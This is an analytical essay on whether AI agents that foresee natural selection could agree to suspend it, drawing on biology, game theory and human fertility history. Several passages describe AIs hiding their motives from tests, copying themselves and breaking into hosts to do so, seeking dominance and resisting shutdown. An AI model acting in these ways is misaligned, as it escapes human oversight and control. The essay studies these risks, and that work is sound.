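# Could AI agents that foresee natural selection agree to suspend it?

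## Natural selection, foresight and the case for an agreement

Natural selection is change in a population caused by heritable differences among its members that affect how many copies or successors they leave. It shaped every living thing without a plan. It could also act on AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision) if they come to copy and alter themselves. Unlike bacteria, such agents could foresee selection. They might dislike how it would change them and agree to suspend it, by ensuring that differences in values no longer determine whose values spread.

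### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) takes as its starting point. Individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). The different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents that contribute more to future generations must tend to have offspring that do so as well (heredity). Selection happens wherever all three conditions hold. They don't refer to genes or require the individuals to be alive.

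A population of copyable AI agents could meet the conditions in an ordinary way. Suppose a firm runs ten thousand copies of one agent. It gives some of them different instructions or a little extra training, and every month it deletes the copies that earned least and duplicates the ones that earned most. Each duplicate has the same instructions as its original and the same weights (the numbers that store what a trained model has learned). After a year, the population consists of the variants that earned most. If a willingness to mislead customers raised earnings, it will have spread without anyone at the firm asking for it.

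Digital inheritance differs from biological inheritance in several ways. Cells with nuclei make at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs of DNA they copy, and biological evolution draws on those errors, whereas a computer can copy a file perfectly. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask whether variation among AIs would come from stray errors or from deliberate changes by designers, and whether the changes would be small tweaks or wholesale redesigns. They also expect AI lineages to borrow freely from one another, as bacteria swap genes, which would blur the lines of descent and weaken selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, adds that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. An agent that learned a new skill could pass it to every copy within a day. Exact copying helps an agent that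 wants its values to outlast it, but it is just as useful to a faster-growing rival with other values.

### What competition does to those caught in it

Under Malthusian competition, a population grows until resources per head fall to the minimum needed for survival. Humans lived this way until the industrial revolution, when wealth began to grow faster than the population. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi warns that the escape may be temporary. If fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, growth per head must eventually stop, and a rising population could then push incomes back to subsistence. Agents that copy themselves could reach subsistence much sooner. Somebody has a reason to run another copy as long as it earns more than its hardware and electricity cost, so the copying stops only when that surplus is gone.

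In a race to the bottom, each party gives up something it values to keep up with the others, and all end up worse off than if none had. The rise of farming is a plausible example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life.

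Value erosion, a term from the AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe, is the loss of what people care about through competitive pressure. In an example with invented figures, two kinds of agent start in equal numbers. One spends all its income on copies of itself and doubles every round, while the other spends a little on music and grows by a factor of 1.9. The first kind outnumbers the second by 13 to 1 after 50 rounds and by 169 to 1 after 100. Music lovers then make up well under one percent of the population, though none of them has changed its mind or been attacked. Any steady difference in growth rates ends this way, unless the slower kind adopts the faster kind's strategy for as long as the contest lasts (Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that it can). Assadi describes the same process in an uncoordinated civilisation spreading through space, where agents that want resources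 for anything besides making more of themselves might gradually lose out to agents that want nothing else.

Animals have no way out of such contests. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills his predecessor's cubs, because their mothers then become fertile again sooner. Lions would probably raise more cubs overall if no male did this. But a gene that made a male spare the cubs would leave fewer copies of itself in the next generation, and selection would not preserve it for a benefit that would arrive only if every other male changed too. Genes have no foresight, and a lion, though he has a mind of sorts, cannot picture the result of infanticide over a thousand generations, propose to the neighbouring males that they all stop, or check whether one of them has cheated. Cooperation does evolve among animals, mostly where it helps relatives or where the other party returns the favour.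 It evolves because it leads to more offspring, and it tends to disappear where it no longer does.

Unlike the lion, a human forager may well have foreseen that farming would mean worse food and more illness. But this would not have helped much, because Stone Age foragers had no way to coordinate across a continent, let alone the world. Even when people foresee a bad outcome, each still does what the competition rewards unless they can make and enforce an agreement.

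### Hendrycks's warning and the reply

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AIs. He used "selfish" roughly as biologists do, to describe an agent whose behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

Hendrycks argues first that a competitive economy will satisfy Lewontin's conditions, because it will contain many different AI systems and companies will copy and imitate some more than others. He also argues that selection usually produces selfish creatures, since altruism evolves only in special circumstances, chiefly among kin and between parties that can return favours. An AI far more capable than humans would not be their kin and would gain little from their favours. Companies would start this process through decisions that each look sensible on their own. A company that tells its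 agents never to break the law leaves them fewer options than a rival whose agents merely avoid getting caught, so it tends to lose ground. Companies also hand AI more and more decisions because it decides faster and more cheaply, and a company that holds back falls behind. Hendrycks saw an early sign of this in the move from rule-based programs, which engineers could read, to deep learning systems whose abilities surprise their makers.

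He did not think the outcome was inevitable. He urged companies and nations to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure, and he expected AIs to benefit too, because unchecked selection would lock them into arms races with one another.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. They object that Hendrycks moves from this undemanding sense of natural selection to a narrower one, blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Blind selection is the kind that tends to produce selfishness. Dog breeding also satisfies all three conditions, yet many breeds came out meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating. Control over reproduction separates domestication from wild evolution, and at the time of their paper humans still decided which AI systems to build, release and discard. Domesticated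 AI is not necessarily safe, because its traits depend on what the breeder wants. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

Unlike a single breeder, however, competing firms can produce outcomes that none of them intended. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power grew safer over decades of commercial competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and its workings are so opaque, but they see no reason why those features should favour selfishness in particular. They also consider an AI that recognises the breeder's test and hides its motives. They argue that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deceit cannot explain how selfishness arose. That is a fair point about the origin of selfishness, but a trait that appears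 by accident in training can still spread by selection if the copies that have it pass the tests and do better in use.

Their discussion of AIs outside human control bears most directly on an agreement. They argue that such systems need not fall back under blind selection, because they could plan their own evolution by explicit criteria. A superintelligence would have little reason to put up with a clumsy process that it could replace. This argument is persuasive for one lineage but much weaker for many. An agent that designs its own successors can keep blind variation out of its own line, but it can't control how many successors its rivals make. If a hundred lineages steer themselves with perfect foresight, some towards growth and others towards something else, the population as a whole still shifts towards growth, exactly as it did with the music lovers, without anyone having chosen that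 shift. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. To avoid it, the lineages would need some way to restrain one another, unless a single power at the top (Nick Bostrom's "singleton") did it for them or each could hold its own against faster-growing rivals.

The two sides agree about what would happen if AIs came to reproduce without human supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich, like Hendrycks, expect this to produce agents that seek dominance and resist any attempt to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates again.

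The current dispute is over how close that is. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without humans doing either. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds the distinction close to his own but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and other work in which they broke into host computers to do so. They also doubt that breeding is safe, because a breeder can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

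The self-copying results are serious evidence about copying, one ingredient of natural selection, but weaker evidence about selection itself, because escaped copies multiply without evolving if they are all alike or if their differences don't affect their success. Müller and colleagues grant that evolution did not produce these abilities, and that present systems may be only at the first steps. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want a reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls, which would at least give the two camps something to measure.

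According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors propose absolute and centralised human control over AI reproduction as the remedy. Agents under that control have nothing to agree about, so an agreement among them matters where they have some say over their own copying, either because humans granted it or because humans lost control.

### The argument in five premises

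A restraint agreement is an agreement among agents to forgo some competitive advantage so that none of them has to seek it. A defector is a party that breaks the agreement, and a newcomer is an agent that appears after it is made and never consented to it. The argument that AI agents could suspend selection by such an agreement has the following premises, each followed by the main objection to it.

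1. Capable agents foresee where competition leads. Against this, the long-run effects of a policy may be too tangled for any agent to predict, however capable.
2. Most of them would dislike the result. Against this, some agents may want growth for its own sake, and a future that nobody chose need not be a bad one.
3. They can make agreements and verify that the parties keep them. Against this, each party has reasons to hide its strength and its plans, and to go back on its word once it has the upper hand.
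4. They can hold defectors and newcomers to the terms. Against this, one lineage that slips away and copies itself freely may outgrow the rest before they can act.
5. They still have values worth keeping when they agree. Against this, competition among the firms and states that build the agents may have reshaped those values before any agent could bargain.

If all five hold, agents of this kind could stop differences in values from determining whose values spread. They might still fail to do so, since parties with every reason to agree sometimes don't.

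An agent could have the foresight and the dislike by itself without slowing its rivals down. The third premise requires at least two agents that can believe each other. The fourth requires power over agents that may not want to cooperate, and how much power depends on how many agents share the dislike in the second premise. If every agent disliked the outcome of competition, the parties would mainly have to reassure one another. The claim that most agents dislike it is weaker and probably more realistic, but it leaves room for what Joe Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want expansion for its own sake. A single lineage of them, free to copy itself, is enough to make enforcement necessary.

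The argument also needs all five of its premises to hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of about 33%. The fifth can fail without anyone noticing. Assadi observes that competition may change what the competitors value, so that even if they later stop it and choose their future, it has already influenced their choice. Agents in that position could foresee, negotiate and enforce without a mistake, yet still be protecting values that selection had given them from further selection.

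## What it means to suspend selection, and how organisms do it among their own cells

Selection needs variation, heredity and differences in fitness, so it stops if any one of them is missing. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (Clarke, 2013) lists the ways this can happen inside a group of living things: the members may vary less, their differences may affect their fitness less, or their offspring may not inherit those differences.

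AI agents could suspend selection on their values in any of these three ways. They could all have the same values, as they would if they merged into one mind. They could keep different values and leave equal numbers of successors. Or some could leave more successors than others, as long as the successors got their values from something other than their parents, such as a lottery over a fixed list.

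### An exact definition

An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes this precise. Give every agent a number v for the value in question, such as the weight it puts on expansion, and let w be the number of successors it leaves. From one generation to the next,

change in average v = Cov(w, v) / w̄ + E(w Δv) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of successors, E is the average over all the agents, and Δv is the gap between an agent's v and the average v of its successors. The first term measures selection and is positive when agents with a high v leave more successors. The second term covers any change in values from parent to successor, including value drift (unintended change in the values of an agent, its copies or its successors).

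Suppose half the agents care only about expansion (v = 1) and leave three successors each, while the other half don't care about it (v = 0) and leave one each. The covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the average of v rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. If both kinds leave two successors, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 0.5. The average also stays at 0.5 if the expanders still leave three successors but a coin toss sets every successor's v to 0 or 1, because the second term is then −0.25 and cancels the first.

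An arrangement therefore suspends selection on values if, luck aside, no set of values becomes more common through the success of the agents that hold it. Selection can be suspended to different degrees, and values can still drift. Agents can also still compete on skill, but if the lineage with the best code happens to value expansion, its values will spread along with its code unless its rivals can copy the code without the values.

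Clarke warns that people tend to overlook inheritance outside the genes. Aphids in a single clone are nearly identical genetically, but they carry and pass on different strains of a gut bacterium, and these strains affect how many young they have. Similarly, if agents agreed to freeze their weights but still passed memories and written instructions to their copies, selection could act on those.

### Three borderline cases

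Redirecting selection means changing which traits it favors. Dog breeders do this. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, proposes that a world power could do it too, steering evolution away from bad outcomes by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function". Selection would still continue, because some values would spread at the expense of others.

Selection can also move up a level, so that the members of a group stop competing with one another while the groups go on competing. Clarke calls anything that inhibits selection inside a group a "policing mechanism" and anything that maintains or increases selection between groups a "demarcation mechanism". She argues that an organism needs both. A muscle cell has plenty of policing mechanisms acting on its own parts, but it is not an organism, because the cell itself can no longer take part in selection.

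A birth quota, a tax on expansion and a cartel all look like ways to suspend selection. A quota of exactly one successor per agent does suspend it, because every agent then has the same fitness, w. A quota of at most one leaves some room for selection, because some agents would fail to replace themselves. Godfrey-Smith (2018) points out in *Individuals* that when a parent can only replace itself, differences in fitness can arise only while the population shrinks. The places left vacant would have to go to somebody. A lottery for them would keep selection suspended, whereas an auction would give them to the agents that most wanted to expand. A workable quota would also have to limit computing power, since an agent limited to one successor could make that successor a thousand times larger. Biologists have long had a similar problem telling reproduction from growth in plants such as the quaking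 aspen, where hundreds of "trees" can share one root system.

The tax usually redirects selection. In the earlier example, the expanders double every round and the music lovers grow by a factor of 1.9. A 5% tax on the expanders' growth brings their factor down to 1.9 as well, and selection between the two kinds stops. At 3%, the expanders still outnumber the music lovers by 8 to 1 after 100 rounds, compared with 169 to 1 without the tax. At 10%, the music lovers outnumber the expanders by 223 to 1. Only one rate suspends selection, and that rate changes whenever either side's growth rate does.

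A cartel can suspend selection among its members by having them share their gains equally, but it still competes with everyone outside. If its members' values make it grow more slowly than the outsiders, those values become relatively less common, just as they would have without the cartel. A restraint agreement among the agents of one firm or one country would have the same problem.

### How bodies restrain their cells

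No lion can call off infanticide, but the cells inside a lion have largely stopped competing with one another. Although they still meet the minimal conditions for selection, Godfrey-Smith describes them as "partly de-Darwinized" because they have lost much of what makes for significant evolution. They lost it when their ancestors became parts of a larger organism that reproduces as a whole.

A body reduces variation among its cells by starting from one cell, so all its later cells begin with nearly the same genes. Mutations still make them differ. Godfrey-Smith cites an estimate by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that a human body, with about a trillion cell divisions a day, produces every possible single-letter change to its DNA hundreds of times in that day. AI agents copied from one original would also start to differ as soon as they began to learn.

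A separate germ line limits which cells can pass on their traits to the next generation. In mammals, only a small set of cells reserved for making eggs and sperm can give rise to a new animal. A skin cell that divides twice as fast as its neighbours leaves more descendants, but they all die with the body. Godfrey-Smith thinks the germ line also makes a cell's success independent of its own character, because whether a cell joins the germ line depends on where it sits in the embryo.

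Programmed cell death removes many of the variants that arise anyway. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes overlapping checks on cell division, along with mechanisms that make a cell destroy itself or permanently stop dividing if it starts to multiply when it shouldn't. Michod (2022) counts a separate germ line and the policing of cells among the first true functions of the group rather than of its cells.

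A similar arrangement limits competition among genes. An animal has two versions of most genes, one from each parent, and when it makes eggs or sperm, each version normally has an equal chance of getting in. A gene can then do better only by helping the whole animal leave more young. Some stretches of chromosome get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, often carrying harmful genes with them. This puts the rest of the genome at a disadvantage, so selection favours genes that suppress the effect. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the result to a "parliament of genes".

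### Frank's model of mutual policing

Relatives restrain themselves to some extent, because each shares genes with those it would harm. But much of life consists of groups whose members are not close relatives, and Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how selection could produce restraint there. He set the model out again in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003). Each individual has two traits, competitiveness (z), which is its effort to take more than its share, and policing (a), its effort to repress competition by its neighbours. Its fitness is

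w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

where ā and z̄ are the averages in its group. The first factor is the vigour it has left after paying for policing (at cost c) and for competing (at cost d). The second is its share of the group's resources: policing ensures that a proportion ā is divided fairly, and individuals get the rest in proportion to their competitiveness. The third is the success of the whole group, which unrestrained competition reduces.

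In the simplest case competing costs nothing (d = 0). If nobody polices, competitiveness settles at 1 − r, where r is an individual's relatedness to its group, itself included, and everyone ends up with a fitness of r. Now let one individual begin to police a little. For each unit of policing it loses cr, the cost c applied to its fitness of r. It gains r(1 − r), because the group's average policing rises by r and represses competition that stood at 1 − r. Policing therefore spreads from nothing when r(1 − r) is greater than cr, or

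r < 1 − c

In a group of ten unrelated individuals, relatedness (r) is 0.1, since each makes up a tenth of the group. Competition destroys 90% of what the group could have had, and policing spreads at any cost below 0.9. In a group of near-clones (r = 0.95), the cost must be below 0.05, because relatives already hold back and there is little competition left to repress. So policing spreads most easily among unrelated individuals who would otherwise ruin one another, which is encouraging for agents built by different makers with different values.

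In the model, policing can also increase individuals' underlying competitiveness, because they put more effort into getting round it. Frank compares them to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure does no harm at depth but bursts it at the surface. If policing suddenly stopped, such a group could be worse off than one that had never policed at all. A higher cost of competing (a larger d) weakens this effect. An agreement among AI agents would therefore be safer if it made preparing to break out harder, as well as blocking the attempt.

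Frank also found that small differences in strength shift most of the policing to stronger individuals, who give up a smaller fraction of their fitness to do it. If the same held among AI agents, the enforcers would tend to be those with the most power to abuse the role.

### Policing in bees and wasps

Insect colonies provide a test. In many species of bee, ant and wasp, the workers cannot found a colony, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers or the queen often eat these eggs, a form of policing. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, the only ten species with enough data at the time. They measured how much policing reduced the survival of workers' eggs relative to the queen's, and how many workers had active ovaries. Four of the ten species show the range of results.

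| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Saxon wasp (*Dolichovespula saxonica*) | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| A paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94. In colonies with a queen, workers reproduced more where they were more closely related (a correlation of 0.82), the opposite of what relatedness alone would predict. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, more closely related workers reproduced less. Wenseleers and Ratnieks conclude that sanctions are now the main thing that keeps workers from laying eggs, though they think high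 relatedness was probably necessary for worker behaviour to evolve.

The evidence covers only ten species, and losing a queen changes more in a colony than its policing. But goodwill does not easily explain why more than a third of honeybee workers activate their ovaries when the queen is gone, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when she is present. Effective policing also seems to deter workers from laying, which leaves few eggs to remove. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) used a model to argue that few workers in many species try to reproduce because laying an egg is not worthwhile when nestmates will almost certainly eat it.

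### Cancer

Cancer occurs when the restraints on cells fail. Aktipis and colleagues describe it as cheating on five kinds of cooperation. Cancer cells multiply without limit, survive when they should die, stop doing their specialised work, take more than their share of resources and damage the tissue around them. Complex multicellular life has evolved at least seven times, and Aktipis and colleagues found growths of improperly specialised cells in every form of multicellular life. Cancer probably appeared almost as soon as animals did, about a billion years ago according to the review *Cancer*. No lineage is known to have eliminated cheating cells.

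Some organisms have come close to suspending selection among their cells. More than 9,000 post-mortem examinations found cancer in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds. Whales and elephants get less cancer than their number of cells would suggest, and more than 380 examinations of laboratory naked mole rats found no malignant tumour. An organism can evidently restrain selection among trillions of cells for decades, though this takes constant work.

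An ordinary tumour dies with the body it kills, so its cell line ends there. Clarke notes exceptions such as devil facial tumour disease, in which cancer cells pass from one Tasmanian devil to another and so outlive each animal they kill. A defector among AI agents would likewise be far more dangerous if it could copy itself to hardware outside the agreement. Defectors may also cooperate with one another. *Principles of cooperation across systems* raises the possibility that cells in advanced cancers evolve a new division of labour that benefits the tumour at the body's expense.

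### Restraint without rival groups

The restraints in bodies and colonies evolved without a designer, because bodies and colonies that had them left more descendants than those without them. Competition between groups still maintains them. For example, a mutation that weakens an animal's defences against cancer tends to disappear because the animals that carry it die young.

If an agreement covered every AI agent, there would be no rival groups. In Frank's formula, the third factor, group success, favours policing only because some groups do better than others. If the whole population forms a single group, that factor is the same for everyone. An individual that stops policing then saves the effort and loses nothing relative to its neighbours, so policing declines, even though everyone would be better off if it continued.

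Bostrom describes the same weakness in a world under a single power. A country that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its rivals, lose people to them, import their ideas or be invaded. A bad world government would face none of these correctives. In a talk in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that human kindness and the urge to punish cheats came from competition, because groups that cooperated beat those that did not. He expects that creatures freed from competition would mostly drift into strange behaviour that they would not value themselves. If he is right, an agreement that ended all competition would remove the process that had kept its members cooperative, and they would have to use foresight to maintain their cooperation.

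Foresight has advantages over evolution in guarding against defectors. Evolution strengthens a body's defences only after many bodies with weaker ones have died, and it does little about cancers that strike after an animal has finished breeding. AI agents could look for faults before any defector found them. They could release simulated defectors into a copy of their inspection system, see which got through, and install the repair everywhere the same day. They could also plan for failures centuries away. Millidge suggests that AIs might read one another's internal workings so well that cheating would become very hard, and Bostrom thinks that with good enough surveillance a single world power might be stable forever.

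This works well against faults that agents know how to look for, but it does less to keep them looking. No cell has to decide whether the body's defences are worth the energy, but the parties to an agreement would have to keep inspecting through long periods in which nothing went wrong, and each would be tempted to leave the work to the others. They could write the duty to inspect into the agreement from the start, but somebody would still have to notice if the inspectors grew lax.

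Bostrom suggests that a good world power might deliberately maintain different societies within itself, which would give it something to compare itself with. This would bring selection back if successful societies took over the territory of failing ones, because their values would again spread at the expense of others. But if failing societies could copy a better inspection system and keep their own values, the parties could correct flaws in the agreement without restarting the competition it was meant to end.

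## How far foresighted humans have restrained competition

Humans are so far the only creatures that understand natural selection, so their history is the only existing test of how far foresight can restrain competition. Some people saw where unlimited breeding might lead before anyone had a theory of natural selection. Thomas Malthus published his warning about population in 1798, six decades before *On the Origin of Species*.

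### Farming as a change nobody chose

Farmers displaced foragers even though the farmers ate worse and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. Farming spread through thousands of years of fighting over land, and each generation saw only a small part of the change. Even foragers who foresaw the outcome could not have prevented it, because they had no way to coordinate.

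Modern societies seem freer from competitive pressure. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it would probably make them richer. Constitutions and religions also last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones available. But Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. Selection among institutions takes time, and technology now changes so fast that an institution suited to current conditions has little chance to spread before they change. If technology slowed down, selection could catch up. Some uncompetitive practices may therefore survive only because conditions keep changing, even though no one has suspended competition.

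### Falling birth rates and the argument that they cannot last

Malthus argued that the poor could not permanently escape poverty, because any improvement in their condition would mean more surviving children and so more people to feed. He was wrong about the two centuries that followed. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, notes that the world economy had grown by about 3% a year over the previous three decades, while population growth had slowed to just over 1%. Families shrank most in rich countries, where Malthus would have expected them to grow. But wealth may not be the main cause. According to *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025), richer countries do have lower fertility, but over the past 60 years the countries whose incomes grew most did not see much larger falls in fertility than others.

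Whatever the underlying cause, couples had fewer children mostly because they wanted fewer. They didn't need their neighbours to promise to do the same, so the decline in births was not an agreement to restrain competition.

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, thought that such restraint would undo itself. According to Time's summary in *Million-Year Prophecy*, his book *The Next Million Years* (1952) forecast that humans would multiply until starvation stopped them, no matter what science, government and religion did. General Frederick Osborn, an American supporter of family planning, objected that people would regulate their numbers if each family freely planned its size. Darwin restated his argument in *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (1953).

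Darwin asked his readers to imagine a cheap contraceptive that anybody could use, which he called "the pill" several years before one went on sale. People who used it would tend to have smaller families than those who refused it. In prosperous times most children of large families would survive, so the refusers would supply a growing share of each generation. Darwin expected religious creeds that condemned the pill to gain the most, since most children adopt their parents' creed. Over thousands of years he also expected human instincts to change. Sexual desire had been enough to produce children in the past, but with contraception it no longer was, so selection would favour people who wanted children for their own sake. He thought this process would be painless and almost unnoticed. He also said that his argument "falls to the ground" if contraception turns out not to limit families.

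The ecologist Garrett Hardin used Darwin's reasoning to argue against appeals to conscience. His paper *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes herders who share a pasture. Each herder gets the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails. An appeal to hold back affects only people with a conscience. If the appeal is to have fewer children, those people leave fewer descendants than the people who ignore it, and conscience becomes rarer. The argument holds whether children inherit conscience genetically or learn it from their parents.

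The argument has four premises:

1. People differ in how readily they limit their families.
2. Those who don't limit them have more descendants in the long run, as well as more children.
3. Children tend to take after their parents in this respect.
4. Nothing else changes family size faster than selection does.

People differ in how many children they have, and large families seem to keep their advantage in later generations, even though parents of few children could in principle make up the loss by giving each child a better start. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that small families in Sweden raised their descendants' social position but still left fewer descendants. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, likewise found no evidence that small families make up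 the loss. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether children take after their parents and how quickly everything else changes.

### Whether family size runs in families

Family size runs in families, though not strongly. Victorian researchers found correlations of only 0.04 to 0.21 between the fertility of mothers and daughters in the British upper classes, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. Later twin studies found a larger genetic influence. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite research on Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility (the share of the variation that genetic differences account for) was near zero before birth rates began to fall and rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the decline. They suggest that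 genetic differences began to influence family size because of contraception and new preferences. In another Danish study, the 8.8% of people with four or more siblings produced 15.1% of their generation's children.

Collins and Page asked what this would do to the world's population. The United Nations assumed that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it hovers around a long-term average. They replaced that assumption with a formula that animal breeders use:

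change in f = (h² / g) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in, h² is heritability and g is the number of five-year periods in a generation. They set h² at 0.3, the middle of the usual estimates, and g at 6. The average θ is larger than f because it counts a family with six children six times and a childless couple not at all.

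| Projection for the end of the century | United Nations method | Heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Population of Europe | 660 million | about 800 million |

With heritable fertility, the chance that world population would stabilise this century fell below 5%. Collins and Page warn that new technology or new ways of living could delay the rise in birth rates or change its speed.

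Their formula allows for such changes even less than this caveat suggests. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events, in which θ is always exactly f + 1. Once a country's birth rate has fallen, the formula therefore adds 0.05 children per woman every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whether women have one child on average or five. It sets no upper limit on birth rates and has no term for what people want apart from what they inherit. Applied to the past, it would have predicted decades of rising birth rates in rich countries where they stayed low or fell. Fertility in the European Union has since fallen further, from 1.57 children per woman in 2016 to 1.38 in 2023, according to Eurostat. Seven years are too few to refute a forecast about generations, but the drop shows that other influences can easily outweigh a gain of 0.05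 every five years.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, gave culture a larger role. In their models, people inherit a preference for a large or a small family, but they can adopt a way of life only if they see others living that way. As Colleran describes the models, 80% of people start with a hidden preference for small families. When a small-family way of life appears, it spreads quickly among them and births fall. If children inherit their parents' preferences faithfully, the minority who prefer large families then grows each generation until it dominates. Small families can persist if children inherit preferences loosely and can hold several at once, but only while new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

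How strongly family size is inherited matters a great deal, and the inheritance doesn't seem to be getting stronger. *Cross-National Patterns* found that the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes was still positive across 28 developed countries but had stopped rising. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the correlation was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s.

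Weak inheritance can stop a large-family group from growing. If women in such a group have 1.4 daughters each, but 30% of the daughters leave its way of life, each woman has on average only 0.98 daughters who stay, and the group shrinks unless outsiders join it. Bostrom gives the contrasting example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposed birth control and grew despite many departures because the average woman had nine children. At that birth rate, leaving aside early deaths, a group could lose three-quarters of its children and still grow slightly. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, however, so even a strict creed may not keep birth rates high.

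Selection can favor larger families without bringing back Malthusian competition. If one group averages 1.8 children per woman and another 1.3, the first becomes a larger share of the population while both groups shrink.

Darwin's claim was about thousands of years, and the evidence covers little more than one century. Bostrom partly agrees with him, writing that Malthus would eventually be right if social and economic conditions stayed as they are. But conditions have kept changing, and children still pick up ideas from people other than their parents. Colleran describes models in which small-family preferences spread despite strong natural selection against them, because people learn them from teachers and peers.

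AI agents that copied themselves could lose both of these protections. A human child inherits a mixture of two parents' genes and then spends twenty years among other people, whereas a copied agent can start with exactly its parent's values. In Collins and Page's formula, perfect inheritance would raise the gain from 0.3 to 1 extra offspring per generation. A generation might also last a day instead of thirty years. Agents could still learn new values from one another after copying, but an agent that wanted to keep its values would probably guard against this. If that agent valued expansion, its success in keeping its values would strengthen Darwin's argument.

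### Appeals to conscience and enforced rules

Darwin had little faith in appeals to reason, because he observed that religions and philosophies had preached virtue for thousands of years and societies still needed criminal law and police. Hardin concluded that people should agree to coerce one another, as they do when they vote for taxes they would not pay voluntarily. By the same reasoning, any party that holds back alone is at risk, including an AI company that slows its work while its rivals carry on.

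The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource can often make and enforce such rules themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described about a hundred fishers at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. In the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. After about ten years of trial and error they settled on a system. Every September they listed the licensed fishers and the usable sites, which were spaced so that one net would not block the next, and drew lots for starting places. From September to January each boat moved one site east every day, and from January to May it moved one site west, to match the migration of the fish. This gave everyone a turn at the best sites.

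This system needed hardly any inspectors. A fisher whose turn had come at a good site would arrive early and find anyone who had taken it. The others would support him because they wanted their own turns respected. In terms of Frank's model of policing, described earlier, the fishers gave up almost nothing to police each other. They usually settled the few disputes in the local coffeehouse, and they left a copy of the list with the mayor and the police. Nobody had to be unusually generous, so a selfish fisher gained little by joining and then cheating.

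Alanya's rules were only a partial success. They decided who fished where but did not limit the total catch, and Ostrom classed the arrangement as fragile. Fishers at Bodrum, further west, did worse. Larger trawlers and boats serving tourists kept arriving, and the competing groups never agreed on effective rules. A rotation like Alanya's, among fishers who know each other, does little to restrain newcomers who are not part of it.

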